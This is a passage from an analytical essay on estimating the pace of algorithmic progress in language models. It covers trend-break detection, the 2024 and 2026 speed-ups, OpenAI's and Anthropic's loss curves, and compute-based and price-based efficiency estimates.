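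| Stage | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of the window | Start of 2018 | End of 2023 | 6 years |
| Analysis and preprint | End of 2023 | March 2024 | Under 3 months |
| Continued use | March 2024 | February 2026 | 23 months |
| Total lag | Start of 2018 | February 2026 | About 8 years |

If the reference date were the start of 2019, the lag would be about seven years. Even the upper limit of mid-2020 would leave a lag of more than five and a half years. Measuring the pace of discovery, rather than the pace at which improved models appear, would add perhaps another year. About three-quarters of the eight years comes from the window itself, so faster publication would have helped very little. Refitting the formula every year would have removed most of the two years of continued use, but if the window's starting date stays fixed, adding a year of new models moves the midpoint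 forward by only six months.

AI companies probably have much more recent figures. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that they measure their own algorithmic progress every few months and calls on them to publish the data. A company can train models with an old and a new recipe, using known compute, and compare the results, so it does not need data from a decade of other people's models.

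### Does the date matter if progress is steady?

The date an estimate describes matters only if the rate of progress changes. If efficiency improved by the same factor every year, any weighted average of the years would give that factor, and an estimate centred on 2018 would be just as good for 2026. A long window would then be an advantage, because it would reduce noise without making the estimate less current. Controlling for compute would also cause no complications, since Kunievsky shows that the regression recovers the true coefficient when the outcome is linear in date and the controls.

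The logic is sound, and Besiroglu, one of the researchers behind the estimate, favours its premise. Quoted in MIT CSAIL's *From recurrent networks to GPT-4*, Besiroglu prefers the explanation that algorithmic progress stayed roughly constant while developers greatly increased compute, which would explain why algorithms accounted for a shrinking share of the improvement in language models. But the fit cannot support the premise, because the formula has only one rate for the whole period and would return a single rate even if progress had sped up or slowed down.

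Ho and colleagues tested for a single change in the rate of progress, placing it at the start of each year from 2016 to 2020 in turn. The central estimate was faster after the change in every case, but only the 2017 split showed a pronounced difference. They found no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, but the test was weak. Because the latest split was at the start of 2020, the test also did not isolate the last years of the window, and it did not cover anything after the window.

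The underlying progress was probably not smooth. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 72% of the measured gain at 2023 compute levels, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from the LSTM to the transformer. The effect of a one-time gain like this on a fitted rate depends heavily on where it falls in the window.

If the 7.2× gain that Ho and colleagues attribute to the transformer had arrived all at once in the middle of a 12-year window, it would have multiplied the fitted yearly factor by 1.28. Without it, an estimate of 2.7× a year would have been 2.1×. The same gain one year before the end of the window would have multiplied the yearly factor by only 1.08, and a gain just before the window opened would not have affected it. Developers actually adopted the transformer over several years, and the dataset contains 103 transformers and 127 other models, so the effect was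 more gradual. Even so, the transformer arrived close to the point in the window where a jump raises the fitted rate most. A later window would exclude the switch to transformers, so the fitted rate could fall even if researchers were still making smaller improvements as fast as before.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* takes this view furthest. It estimates that, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, the core learning algorithm has probably improved by less than 10× in total since 2018, or roughly 30% a year. The estimate excludes better data and longer context, and the post describes itself as a quick piece by a non-expert. But if the estimate is even roughly right, the rate centred on 2018 reflects an unusual period for algorithm design rather than a permanent pace.

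The pace may also differ between small and large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests that, at 10^16 FLOP, a decade of algorithmic progress may amount to only about 20×. Moore's law, a doubling of chip power every two years, would give 32× over the same period.

The assumption of a constant rate is weakest for the period that matters most to a reader in 2026. Epoch AI finds that the capability frontier has moved faster since September 2024. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) interprets a recent investigation of Anthropic as evidence that AI has already at least doubled the company's pace of progress.

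Even a moderate error in the rate would matter for some purposes. GovAI's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no additional compute or human researchers. Progress kept accelerating in 49% of the simulations. The paper describes efficiency progress as close to the boundary between fast enough and too slow, and uncertainty about its rate accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome.

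## How soon a change of pace can be detected

Researchers look for a change of pace by testing for a trend break, a date at which the rate of progress changes. The test needs models released after the break, so some delay is unavoidable. The length of the delay depends on the size of the change, the noise in the data and how many models developers release.

### Testing for a trend break

A basic test fits a straight line and a line that bends once to the same data. The straight line has two parameters, a starting level and a slope. The bent line has two more, the date of the bend and the slope after it. If the bent line fits much better, the pace probably changed.

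A bent line always fits the data at least as well as a straight one, even if the pace never changed, so the difficulty is deciding how much better it must fit to indicate a change. A commenter in *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, an online discussion of a speed-up in AI capabilities, objects that with an extra parameter, a researcher can always fit the last data point perfectly.

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) corrects for this with a penalty for every parameter:

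BIC = n ln(S/n) + k ln n

Here n is the number of models, S is the sum of the squared errors and k is the number of parameters. A lower value is better. With 13 models, two extra parameters add 2 × ln 13, or 5.1, so the bent line must reduce S by about a third to offset this. With 100 models, a 9% reduction is enough.

Another check is to fit both lines to the early data and see which better predicts the rest. A bend that only fits noise will usually make the predictions worse.

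Even a clear result may not show what kind of change took place. A new technique might raise performance once without changing the pace of progress, or it might make progress faster from then on. Either way, the next few models will lie above the old trend. The gap will stay the same after a one-time jump and keep growing if progress has sped up, but it takes more models to see the difference.

### How long detection takes

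A simplified calculation gives a sense of the delay. Suppose a researcher already knows the old trend and the date of the break. The pace rises by δ a year, each model's score has a random error of typical size σ, and developers release r models a year. After T years, the standard error of the estimated change in slope is about σ√(3/(rT³)). The change reaches twice its standard error, a common threshold, when

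T = (12σ²/(rδ²))^(1/3)

Suppose that growth in frontier capability speeds up from 6 to 14 ECI points a year, that scores are typically off by 2 points, and that six frontier models come out each year.

| Case | Months to reach the threshold |
|---|---|
| As described | 6 |
| Speed-up half as large | 9.5 |
| Errors twice as large | 9.5 |
| Twice as many models a year | 4.8 |
| Threshold of three standard errors | 7.9 |

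Doubling the number of models shortens the wait by only a fifth. The times in the table are optimistic. At the dates shown, the researcher would still miss the speed-up about half of the time, because random error is as likely to hide part of a change as to exaggerate it. In practice, the old trend and the date of the break are also uncertain.

A lower threshold would give earlier warnings but more false alarms, especially if researchers repeat the test after every release. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* examines detection with simulated data, where the true date of a speed-up is known, so false alarms are easy to recognise.

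Algorithmic progress is much harder to monitor than capability. Ho and colleagues' formula is typically off by 0.22 in predicting a model's loss, while a year of progress lowers the loss by about 0.10. They had about 19 usable models a year. If the pace doubled, the same calculation gives a delay of 17 months before the change could be detected, assuming the researcher already knows exactly how compute affects loss. The old pace would also be uncertain, and double the preprint's central estimate would be just outside the preprint's 95% interval.

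This helps explain why Ho and colleagues' before-and-after test, which they call under-powered, found a marked difference in pace only when they split the data at 2017. That result is not strong evidence of a lasting change, partly because the dataset contains few earlier models. The transformer also appeared that year, and the move from whole words to word fragments came soon afterwards. A one-time gain from either could look like a faster pace. The central estimate of the pace was faster after the split in all five comparisons, but these use mostly the same models, so they are not independent.

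### The speed-up of 2024

Epoch AI found that the best ECI score began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. The newest model in that analysis is Gemini 3 Flash, released on 17 December 2025. If Epoch AI had not published an earlier version of the finding, it reported the change about 20 months after it happened.

Much of that delay occurred because there was no suitable measure. The Rosetta Stone paper introduced the scale in October 2025, 18 months after the break. In hindsight, the scores suggest that a speed-up could have been visible earlier.

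GPT-4 Turbo scored 127.3 in April 2024. At 6 points a year, the pace of non-reasoning models, the frontier would have reached about 131 that December. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, scored 142.3, with an interval of 139.9 to 143.8. That result alone could have been a one-time jump. But if the frontier had then returned to 6 points a year, it would have reached about 146 in August 2025, when GPT-5 scored 150. The faster pace was therefore fairly clear after 16 months, at least on scores estimated with later benchmark results.

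The date of the break is also uncertain. The first reasoning model, o1-preview, came out in September 2024, five months after the break in Epoch AI's fit. The gap may be a side effect of fitting a line that can bend but not jump. If capabilities jumped in September and then rose faster, such a line would have to bend before September to reach the new level.

METR, a nonprofit that tests the abilities of AI models, had an earlier hint of faster progress in its time-horizon data. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR's original report noted a possible speed-up in 2024, based on only six data points. A later update confirmed it, with time horizons doubling about every 3.5 months in the newer models instead of every 7. Epoch AI puts the speed-up in METR's data at only 40% and dates it to October 2024. Both measures show faster progress, but they differ on when it sped up and by how much.

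Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the speed-up more thoroughly in April. It fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability, including a single straight line, a line with a possible bend, and separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. It fitted each curve to the early data, measured the curve's errors in predicting the next six months, then added one observation and repeated the process.

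On three measures (the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks), separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as the others. The result held under different ways of choosing models, including one designed to keep more frequent releases from looking like faster progress. But several smoothly accelerating curves also predicted well, so the data do not establish that the pace changed on a particular date, or what the pace is now.

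The fourth measure, scores on WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted them best. WeirdML V2 gives models five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not focused their training on such restricted conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so its test could easily have missed a change of pace.

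The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can often check the answer. These tasks suit reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. The evidence for a speed-up in 2024 is strong in these areas, but it may not extend to work that is harder to check.

### A jump or a faster pace at Anthropic

Progress in Anthropic's models sped up later, in late 2025, according to nostalgebraist. In its recent report on the company, METR plotted a version of the capability index that includes unreleased models, and the trend line rises by about 29 points a year, roughly twice the earlier pace. dprkay (2026) redrew the plot with other trend lines in *dprkay's Shortform*. If the arrival of the larger Mythos models caused a jump, the later slope is only 1.63 times the earlier one. Starting the faster trend ten weeks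 after an early version of Mythos gives a ratio of 1.69.

METR argued against a jump with no change in slope, and dprkay accepts that the slope probably changed. They disagree about how much of the gain will continue. A steeper slope adds more every year, but a jump does not repeat until someone makes another advance of the same kind. dprkay also notes that the error bars are very wide and that the apparent break could be noise. Even with access to unreleased models, METR had too few data points for everyone to agree on the trend.

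### OpenAI's losses in 2026

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 22 November 2026) published OpenAI's internal record of its models' loss. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to share such figures as a basis for safety standards. The record covers 13 base models, which are models that have been pre-trained but have not yet gone through reinforcement learning. OpenAI tested them all on the same code, taken from its own codebase and kept out of training.

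Two days later, METR published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), which fitted a line with one bend and found that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. The fit excludes an unreleased internal model. The ratio depends on how one fits the trend, and METR's range is roughly four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

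The data became public about nine months after the break, less than half the delay for the ECI speed-up. OpenAI could have seen the change as soon as it tested the new models.

The sevenfold ratio is so large partly because the earlier slope was so low. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. At 0.022 a year, that drop of 0.08 would take more than three and a half years. Most of the improvement before 2026 therefore came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the loss then stayed nearly flat. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, likewise sees little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart.

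The speed-up is smaller when measured against the earliest models. Epoch AI dates GPT-3.5 to March 2022, a year before GPT-4, so the loss fell by about 0.08 a year between them. The pace since February 2026 is still about twice that, but much of the sevenfold speed-up comes from comparing it with a plateau.

GPT-4.5, an unusually large model, came out in February 2025. Mowshowitz notes that its loss was similar to that of the later GPT-5.5, so some of the fall in loss in 2026 only returned OpenAI to a level it had reached a year earlier. A fit that used only record-setting models, a common choice for capability trends, would probably show a less abrupt break.

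### Two years of research at once

A rival explanation is that OpenAI released a backlog of improvements within a few months. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) points out that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud as the result of two years of research coming together. Spud dates from about March 2026, close to the bend in METR's plot. gw adds that OpenAI was widely known to have failed to scale up pre-training during the previous two years.

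On this account, OpenAI solved its technical problems, applied two years of ordinary research, and then quickly trained several larger models with computing capacity it had previously been unable to use well. gw estimates that five to six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2, and outside estimates put the largest training runs at three to four months, which would leave time for another large run. gw does not claim to know that this happened, but calls it the null hypothesis, or default explanation, and criticises METR for leaving it out of its analysis.

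The explanation fits the long plateau well. It also makes the slope after the break a poor guide to the future, because a company can release a backlog only once. The average over the whole period would be better. OpenAI has reached losses below 0.8, and a model at about 0.76 began producing major results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news. A fall from 0.99 to between 0.76 and 0.80 since March 2022 averages 0.04 to 0.05 a year, about twice METR's earlier slope but less than a third of its later one.

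New models should help decide between the two readings. If the loss keeps falling by 0.156 a year, it will drop by another 0.08 in six months. If OpenAI has used up its backlog and returns to the average rate, the drop will be only about 0.02. Another large increase in OpenAI's training compute would make the test less clear, since it could keep the loss falling quickly even after the backlog was gone.

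### Tokenizers and test data

The shape of OpenAI's curve might also reflect how the company measured the loss. OpenAI changed tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the published figures may not correct for this.

If the new tokenizer split the same code into 10% fewer tokens, a model that predicted the code equally well would have the same total error spread over fewer tokens, so a loss of 0.90 per token would become 1.00. That rise is larger than the entire decline in METR's line before 2026. Such a change, if uncorrected, could have hidden real improvement between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and made the later plateau look like a lack of progress since 2023.

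The tokenizer switch would not explain the fall in 2026, which came long afterward, unless OpenAI changed its tokenizer or its testing again around then. The switch therefore casts more doubt on the earlier slope and the ratio between the two slopes than on the recent improvement.

The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz thinks this is unlikely but possible, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small. One criticism is that the test consists of code and newer models train on more code, so they might have improved more at predicting code than at predicting other text.

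Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* provides some evidence against that criticism. Ivanov measured the perplexity of 19 open-weight models on web text, code and a mixture of other data, all newer than the models' training data, and adjusted for tokenizer differences. The three measures correlated strongly, and the choice between them hardly affected the main result. This makes a distortion from code less likely, though OpenAI's training data may have shifted towards code more than the data used for the models in Ivanov's sample.

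### Anthropic's curve

Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's pre-training loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on 4 December, and METR then updated its analysis. Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. The companies used different test data, so the levels of their curves are not directly comparable.

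The decline also became faster at Anthropic, which makes it less likely that OpenAI's backlog is the whole explanation. But the break at Anthropic is weaker, as one would expect if OpenAI's earlier problems had exaggerated the break at OpenAI. The two curves fit a moderate speed-up at both companies, plus a period of catching up at OpenAI, but do not support a sevenfold speed-up across the field.

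### Why the capability indices show no such break

According to Techkoll, METR finds no trend break in either the ECI or its own METR Capability Index (MCI) to match the much faster improvement that OpenAI's base models may have begun in February 2026. One might expect such a change to show in the models' capability scores. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the MCI.

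In a research note on 5 December, METR proposed what it called a possible explanation. A model's performance depends on how well its base model predicts text and on how well it uses many output tokens, for example to reason through a problem before answering. Both indices let models use output tokens flexibly. METR thinks the balance between these two abilities has changed over time in OpenAI's models, so the indices could rise steadily while the loss first stayed flat and then fell quickly. Techkoll notes that METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its full reports.

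There is good evidence for the first half of this account, that capabilities can improve without a lower loss. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pre-training loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Kaplan, whom Techkoll cites, also writes that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly raised ECI scores but left loss almost unchanged.

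Ivanov estimated the size of this effect in reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same perplexity, the ECI rose by 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight models improved about twice as fast, by 13.3 points a year. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models such as OpenAI's.

The second half of METR's hypothesis is harder to establish. For the indices to show no break, gains from using output tokens must have slowed at about the time gains from pre-training sped up. That would be a coincidence unless the two changes are connected, perhaps because OpenAI moved researchers or compute from reinforcement learning back to pre-training. The hypothesis would be easier to test if developers published scores for the same models with a fixed limit on output tokens.

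A break may also have already happened without yet showing in the capability data. In the earlier example, even a speed-up of 8 points a year took six months to reach the threshold. Ivanov cites an Epoch AI frontier trend of 16.6 points a year, higher than the 14 in that example. The difference could be an early sign of faster progress, but it could also come from revised scores or a different choice of models.

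### More compute or better algorithms

Even a real break in the loss trend would not by itself show that algorithmic progress had sped up, because a base model's loss falls with more compute as well as with better algorithms or data. OpenAI's chart plots loss against date. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, which would help to separate the effect of compute from that of algorithms and data.

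A rough calculation shows how much the missing figures matter. Ho and colleagues' estimated weights imply that loss is roughly inversely proportional to the twentieth root of compute. If this also held for OpenAI's code, a fall in loss from 0.90 to 0.744 in a year would require effective compute to grow by a factor of (0.90/0.744)^20, or about 45.

| Growth in training compute over the year | Efficiency gain needed |
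|---|---|
| 5× | 9× |
| 15× | 3× |
| 45× | None |

The relationship comes from older models and other kinds of text, so the numbers are only illustrative. But the same fall in loss could mean that algorithms improved ninefold in a year, or not at all. On the same assumption, a decline of 0.022 a year before 2026 required effective compute to grow only 1.6× a year. That is well below the usual 5× growth in training compute alone, which fits gw's claim that OpenAI was struggling to scale up.

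Capability trends have the same problem. At the average slope in the Rosetta Stone paper, three ECI points correspond to about 2.1 times as much training compute. If training compute alone had caused a speed-up from 6 to 14 points a year, its growth rate would have had to rise from 5× to about 36× a year. Epoch AI gives a single growth rate of 5× a year since 2020, so training compute is unlikely to explain all of the 2024 speed-up. The extra compute that reasoning models use to answer questions may explain part of the rest.

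METR had access to better evidence for Anthropic. dprkay quotes METR as saying it is confident that the company's speed-up did not come from faster growth in training compute. This rules out one explanation more directly than any analysis of public scores could, although Anthropic did not allow METR to publish most of the supporting data. The speed-up could still have come from something other than better algorithms, such as more reinforcement learning within the same total training compute, better training data or a larger research staff. Two of the eleven Anthropic researchers METR quoted mentioned hiring as a major factor.

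## Evidence that refers to a more recent date

An estimate centred on 2018 is a poor guide to 2026 if the pace of progress has changed since then. Researchers have tried to estimate more recent progress by fitting trend lines only to recent models and by tracking what AI costs to use. Developers could do better still by comparing their own training recipes from one year to the next.

### The least compute for each capability level

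In December 2025, Aaron Scher published an estimate with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that uses only models from March 2023 onwards. Scher took training compute from Epoch AI's database and capability scores from an index by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. At the time, the index was an average of ten benchmarks.

For each capability level (a score of 5, 10, 15 and so on), Scher selected the models that reached that score with less training compute than any earlier model. Scher then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of their compute against release date, and the slope gives the yearly reduction in training compute at that level. This repeats the method of following one level of performance for twelve levels, half of which are shown here.

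| Index score | Record-setting models | First and last | Yearly efficiency factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | March 2023, April 2024 | 70× |
| 20 | 8 | March 2023, July 2025 | 8.6× |
| 25 | 7 | July 2024, July 2025 | 210× |
| 40 | 6 | January 2025, September 2025 | 16.5× |
| 45 | 6 | February 2025, September 2025 | 30,000× |
| 50 | 2 | August 2025, September 2025 | 2.1× |

Scher then averaged the slopes on a logarithmic scale, using subjective weights that left out the highest levels because each had at most two record-setters. The weighted mean is 57× a year, which Scher rounds to a headline figure of 60×, a halving time of two months. The median of the twelve slopes is 16× a year, a halving time of about three months. Without the line for a score of 45, which is fitted to six models, the weighted mean would fall to about 25×, while the median would hardly change.

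The midpoint of the whole window is mid-2024, but the lines for higher scores start later. Averaging the lines' midpoints with Scher's weights gives a reference date of about November 2024. The lag was only about a year when the estimate came out and is about two years as of December 2026.

### Where the 30,000× comes from

The line for a score of 45 begins with xAI's Grok 3, which used a great deal of compute. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored in the same range with much less compute, according to Epoch AI's estimates. Scher does not believe that training became ten times as efficient in that week. But removing Grok 3 does not fix the line, which still gives a rate of more than 3,000× a year.

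Other lines are just as sensitive to which models are included. At a score of 10, the estimate ranges from 1.2× to ten million× a year depending on which single model is left out. The comparison of GPT-5 with Grok 4, which implied a fivefold saving in a month, also leads to an extreme estimate here. Scher left Grok 4 out of the main result because its compute estimate was too uncertain. When Scher included it, the line for a score of 50 covered only two months and gave a factor of more than 10^16 a year. Ho suggests in the Epoch AI newsletter that one can treat such results as outliers and look at the median, but trusts the approach less because of them.

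Short lines magnify errors in the compute estimates. If a line joined just its first and last models, and the first model's estimated compute were twice the true figure, a 28-month line would overstate the yearly factor by about 1.35× and a seven-month line by more than 3×.

Picking record-setters also favours models whose compute has been underestimated. Suppose ten equally efficient models come out in a year and the estimates of their compute are typically off by a factor of two. The lowest of the ten estimates is on average about 2.9× too low, so the record seems to fall even though nothing has improved. An early version of Scher's analysis gave about 200× a year because a couple of models had wrong entries in the database.

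Missing models have a similar effect at the start of a line. GPT-4 is the first model in the data to pass scores of 5, 10, 15 and 20, although weaker models had probably passed some of those scores earlier. Scher could not include them because they lacked a compute estimate or a score. If those models used less compute than GPT-4, the lines start too high and fall too steeply.

### Catching up and moving the frontier

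Scher calls the quantity in these lines catch-up progress, the rate at which the compute needed for a capability falls once somebody has reached it. Frontier progress is the rate at which better algorithms raise the best capability that developers can reach, for a given growth in compute. Measuring frontier progress requires knowing how much compute last year's methods would have needed to match this year's best model, and usually nobody has used those methods to train a model that capable.

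Catching up can be much faster. A follower can train on the leading model's outputs, may know some of the methods behind it, and at least knows that the capability is possible. Suppose one company spends 100 units of compute on a new capability, and another distils the result into a small model with 10 units. The catch-up gain is tenfold, but the second company has not found a way to surpass the first one's model. Ho makes the same point in a footnote to the Epoch AI newsletter, writing that effective compute loses some of its meaning when distilled models are counted.

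Scher deliberately includes distilled models, because future developers will also have existing models to learn from. That is reasonable for predicting how quickly a capability spreads, but it makes 60× a year the wrong number for predicting how quickly the best models will improve.

Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, objected that the result depended on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, two models whose developers had probably used extra compute to make up for weak algorithms. Such models are easy to catch up with, so Shah would prefer separate figures for catching up with Grok or Llama and for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini. When Scher reran the analysis without the two models, the weighted mean fell from 57× to 44× and the median stayed at 16×. Shah accepted that the two models were not the main cause of the result, but he still thought the drop in the mean was large for removing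 only two models, and he trusted the median more.

Shah also argued that the method must be unreliable because its results run from 1.2× to 19,400× a year, even with only the most reliable compute estimates. Scher agreed that the exact number is uncertain but replied that most of the range lies above Scher's previous estimate of 3× a year. Eleven of the twelve lines in the main analysis are steeper than 3× a year. The lines share many models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, but it supports Scher's upward revision better than it supports any particular figure.

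Some of the remaining biases push the estimate up. Scher accepts that newer developers may train more directly for the benchmarks and that test questions may leak into training data. Another commenter worried that Artificial Analysis had only estimated the scores of some older models. This problem seems minor, because when Scher started the analysis in July 2024, after which most scores come from actual tests, the weighted mean was about 70× and the median about 17×.

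Reasoning models are harder to assess. Scher compares two Alibaba models released seven and a half months apart. The newer one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, used about an eleventh of the training compute of Qwen2.5-72B and did better on the tests, which implies algorithmic progress of at least 47× a year. But it also generated about seven times as many tokens. Scher estimates that running the index cost around $38 for the newer model and $3.40 for the older one. Before reasoning training, the two models were about equally capable. Shah considers a comparison of training compute misleading when running costs rise this much. Scher counts reasoning as algorithmic progress, like the transformer, and expects the cost of running a model to matter little for dangerous uses.

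Taking other evidence into account, Scher forecast catch-up progress of 20× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had scored 65.9 in September 2025 with about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, so Scher offered a checkable prediction that some model would score 65 with around 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP by 29 September 2026. Shah predicted 3 × 10^23 FLOP, a gain of almost 13×. The two forecasts are surprisingly close given the extent of the disagreement about method. The deadline has passed, but a fair check needs scores on the 2025 version of the index, and Scher expected its benchmarks to change.

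### What prices show

Using prices avoids the worst data problem in Scher's method, which is having to guess how much compute went into training. A developer posts a price when it releases a model, and anyone can multiply that price by the number of tokens the model uses on a test to get the cost of running the test.

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell by 47% a quarter, or by a factor of 13 a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

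That example is equivalent to more than 80× a year, far above the average, because prices fall fastest for new capabilities. Roodman and Bye find that the rate starts at 75× a year and slows to 4.7× two years later. They suggest that a company can charge a premium until competitors catch up. The 13× figure is therefore an average over capabilities of different ages, and including more new ones would raise it even if nothing else changed.

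Each price is current, but a rate of decline has to be measured over a period. The full report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), gives the rate since 2023, so its reference date is around early 2025, less than two years before December 2026. The underlying prices are also far more accurate than estimates of training compute.

However, the estimated decline depends heavily on which price is measured. In an earlier series from 2025, Epoch AI used the price per token and found declines of 9× to 900× a year, depending on the capability. The price per token does not account for newer models often using many more tokens to answer the same question.

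*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found a much slower decline, using an index of about 21,000 posted prices for more than 3,000 models. Quality-adjusted prices fell by 0.73 log points a year over 2025 and 2026, or about 2.1× a year (e^0.73). The price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell. Part of the gap between 2.1× and 13× probably arises because the index follows the whole market instead of the cheapest model at each level.

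Zhu also removed benchmarks that showed signs of contamination. The ranking of the models barely changed, but the yearly rate moved by 0.49 log points, enough to multiply or divide the yearly factor by 1.6. A benchmark can therefore rank models correctly and still give a misleading rate of progress.

### From prices to algorithms

Prices also fall because chips become cheaper and sellers accept lower profits. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to remove both effects. They combined archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with Epoch AI's records of the tokens each model used on a benchmark, and fitted

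ln(cost of running the benchmark) = β₀ + β₁ × performance + β₂ × t

Performance is the log-odds of the benchmark score, t is time in years, and the price of a fixed performance falls by a factor of e^(−β₂) each year. The main results use only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. Among these models, the price of a fixed performance fell by 5× to 10× a year.

Gundlach and colleagues repeated the fit with open-weight models to reduce the effect of competition. Any company can run these models, so sellers have little room to charge more than the cost of computing. They then divided the result by 1.43, assuming that hardware of a given performance becomes 30% cheaper each year. This left about 3× a year, which they interpret as algorithmic progress.

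| Benchmark | Models | Yearly fall in price | After hardware adjustment | 90% interval after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | Best value, all | 5.3× | 3.7× | 1.7× to 8.1× |
| GPQA Diamond | Best value, open-weight | 4.6× | 3.2× | 1.5× to 6.8× |
| GPQA Diamond | Every open-weight model | 1.2× | 0.85× | 0.4× to 1.7× |
| Mock AIME (mathematics) | Best value, all | 11.7× | 8.2× | 3.7× to 18× |
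| Mock AIME | Best value, open-weight | 4.7× | 3.3× | 1.4× to 7.9× |
| Mock AIME | Every open-weight model | 2.7× | 1.9× | 0.96× to 3.6× |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | Best value, all | 4.7× | 3.3× | 0.5× to 23× |

The two figures for best-value open-weight models agree closely, but both depend on which models are included. When every open-weight model is included, the science benchmark shows no progress after the hardware adjustment. Gundlach and colleagues explain that many developers aim for something other than a cheap benchmark score, such as speed. That may be right, but then 3× a year describes the best-value models on the market, not typical ones.

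The hardware adjustment is also slightly uncertain. According to the title of the Epoch AI analysis behind it, performance per dollar improves by around 30% a year. Dividing by 1.3 instead of 1.43 would give about 3.5×, a small change compared with the width of the intervals.

The effect of competition is harder to estimate. Prices for all best-value models fell only 1.15 times as fast as prices for open-weight ones on the science benchmark, but 2.5 times as fast on the mathematics benchmark. Nils Lehr, a reader of Roodman and Bye's article, raised the related problem that AI companies sell at a loss. A constant subsidy would not affect how fast prices fall. But if a company went from charging its full costs to charging half of them within a year, the price would halve without any technical improvement.

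The middle of Gundlach and colleagues' window is around the start of February 2025, which makes their estimate seven years more current than Ho and colleagues'. Both estimates are about 3× a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* warns against drawing conclusions from that agreement, because one figure is for training a model and the other is for running one. It suggests that companies got cheaper models mostly by distilling large ones into small ones.

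The compute needed to run a model and the compute needed to train it can even move in opposite directions. Processing a token takes an amount of compute that depends mainly on the number of parameters the model uses, while training compute also depends on the amount of data. If a developer halves the size of a network and makes up for it by training on four times as much text, each token takes half as much compute to process, but training takes twice as much. A price series would show a twofold improvement even though training efficiency had halved. The Qwen models show the reverse, with less compute needed for training and more for use.

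The price of training would be a closer measure of the right quantity. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the example of nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, while training nanochat costs $73, roughly 600 times less after seven years. The post attributes roughly a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware and 2.5 to better use of it. The remaining factor of 40, from better algorithms and data, is only 1.7× a year.

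This single comparison has a reference date of about 2022, so it is weak evidence about the present. Its rate is far below Scher's 16× to 60×, which may be partly because the capability is older. Developers had little commercial reason to keep making GPT-2 cheaper after 2019. If catch-up progress slows as a capability ages, as the fall in prices does, extrapolating from the first year after a capability appears would greatly overstate the saving over seven years.

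### Two calculations a developer could make

A developer can measure a year of progress by comparing its old and new recipes. Davidson describes two ways to do this and illustrates them with invented numbers.

In 2025, a company trains its best model with 10^25 FLOP. In 2026, it trains a better one with new algorithms and 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The company also has a scaling curve that shows how the performance of its 2025 recipe improves with more compute.

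The first calculation starts from the new model's performance. According to the 2025 curve, the old recipe would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match it. The new recipe used 3 × 10^25 FLOP, so the efficiency gain is 10/3, or about 3.3×. Davidson guesses that rumours of 10× yearly gains at AI companies come from calculations like this one.

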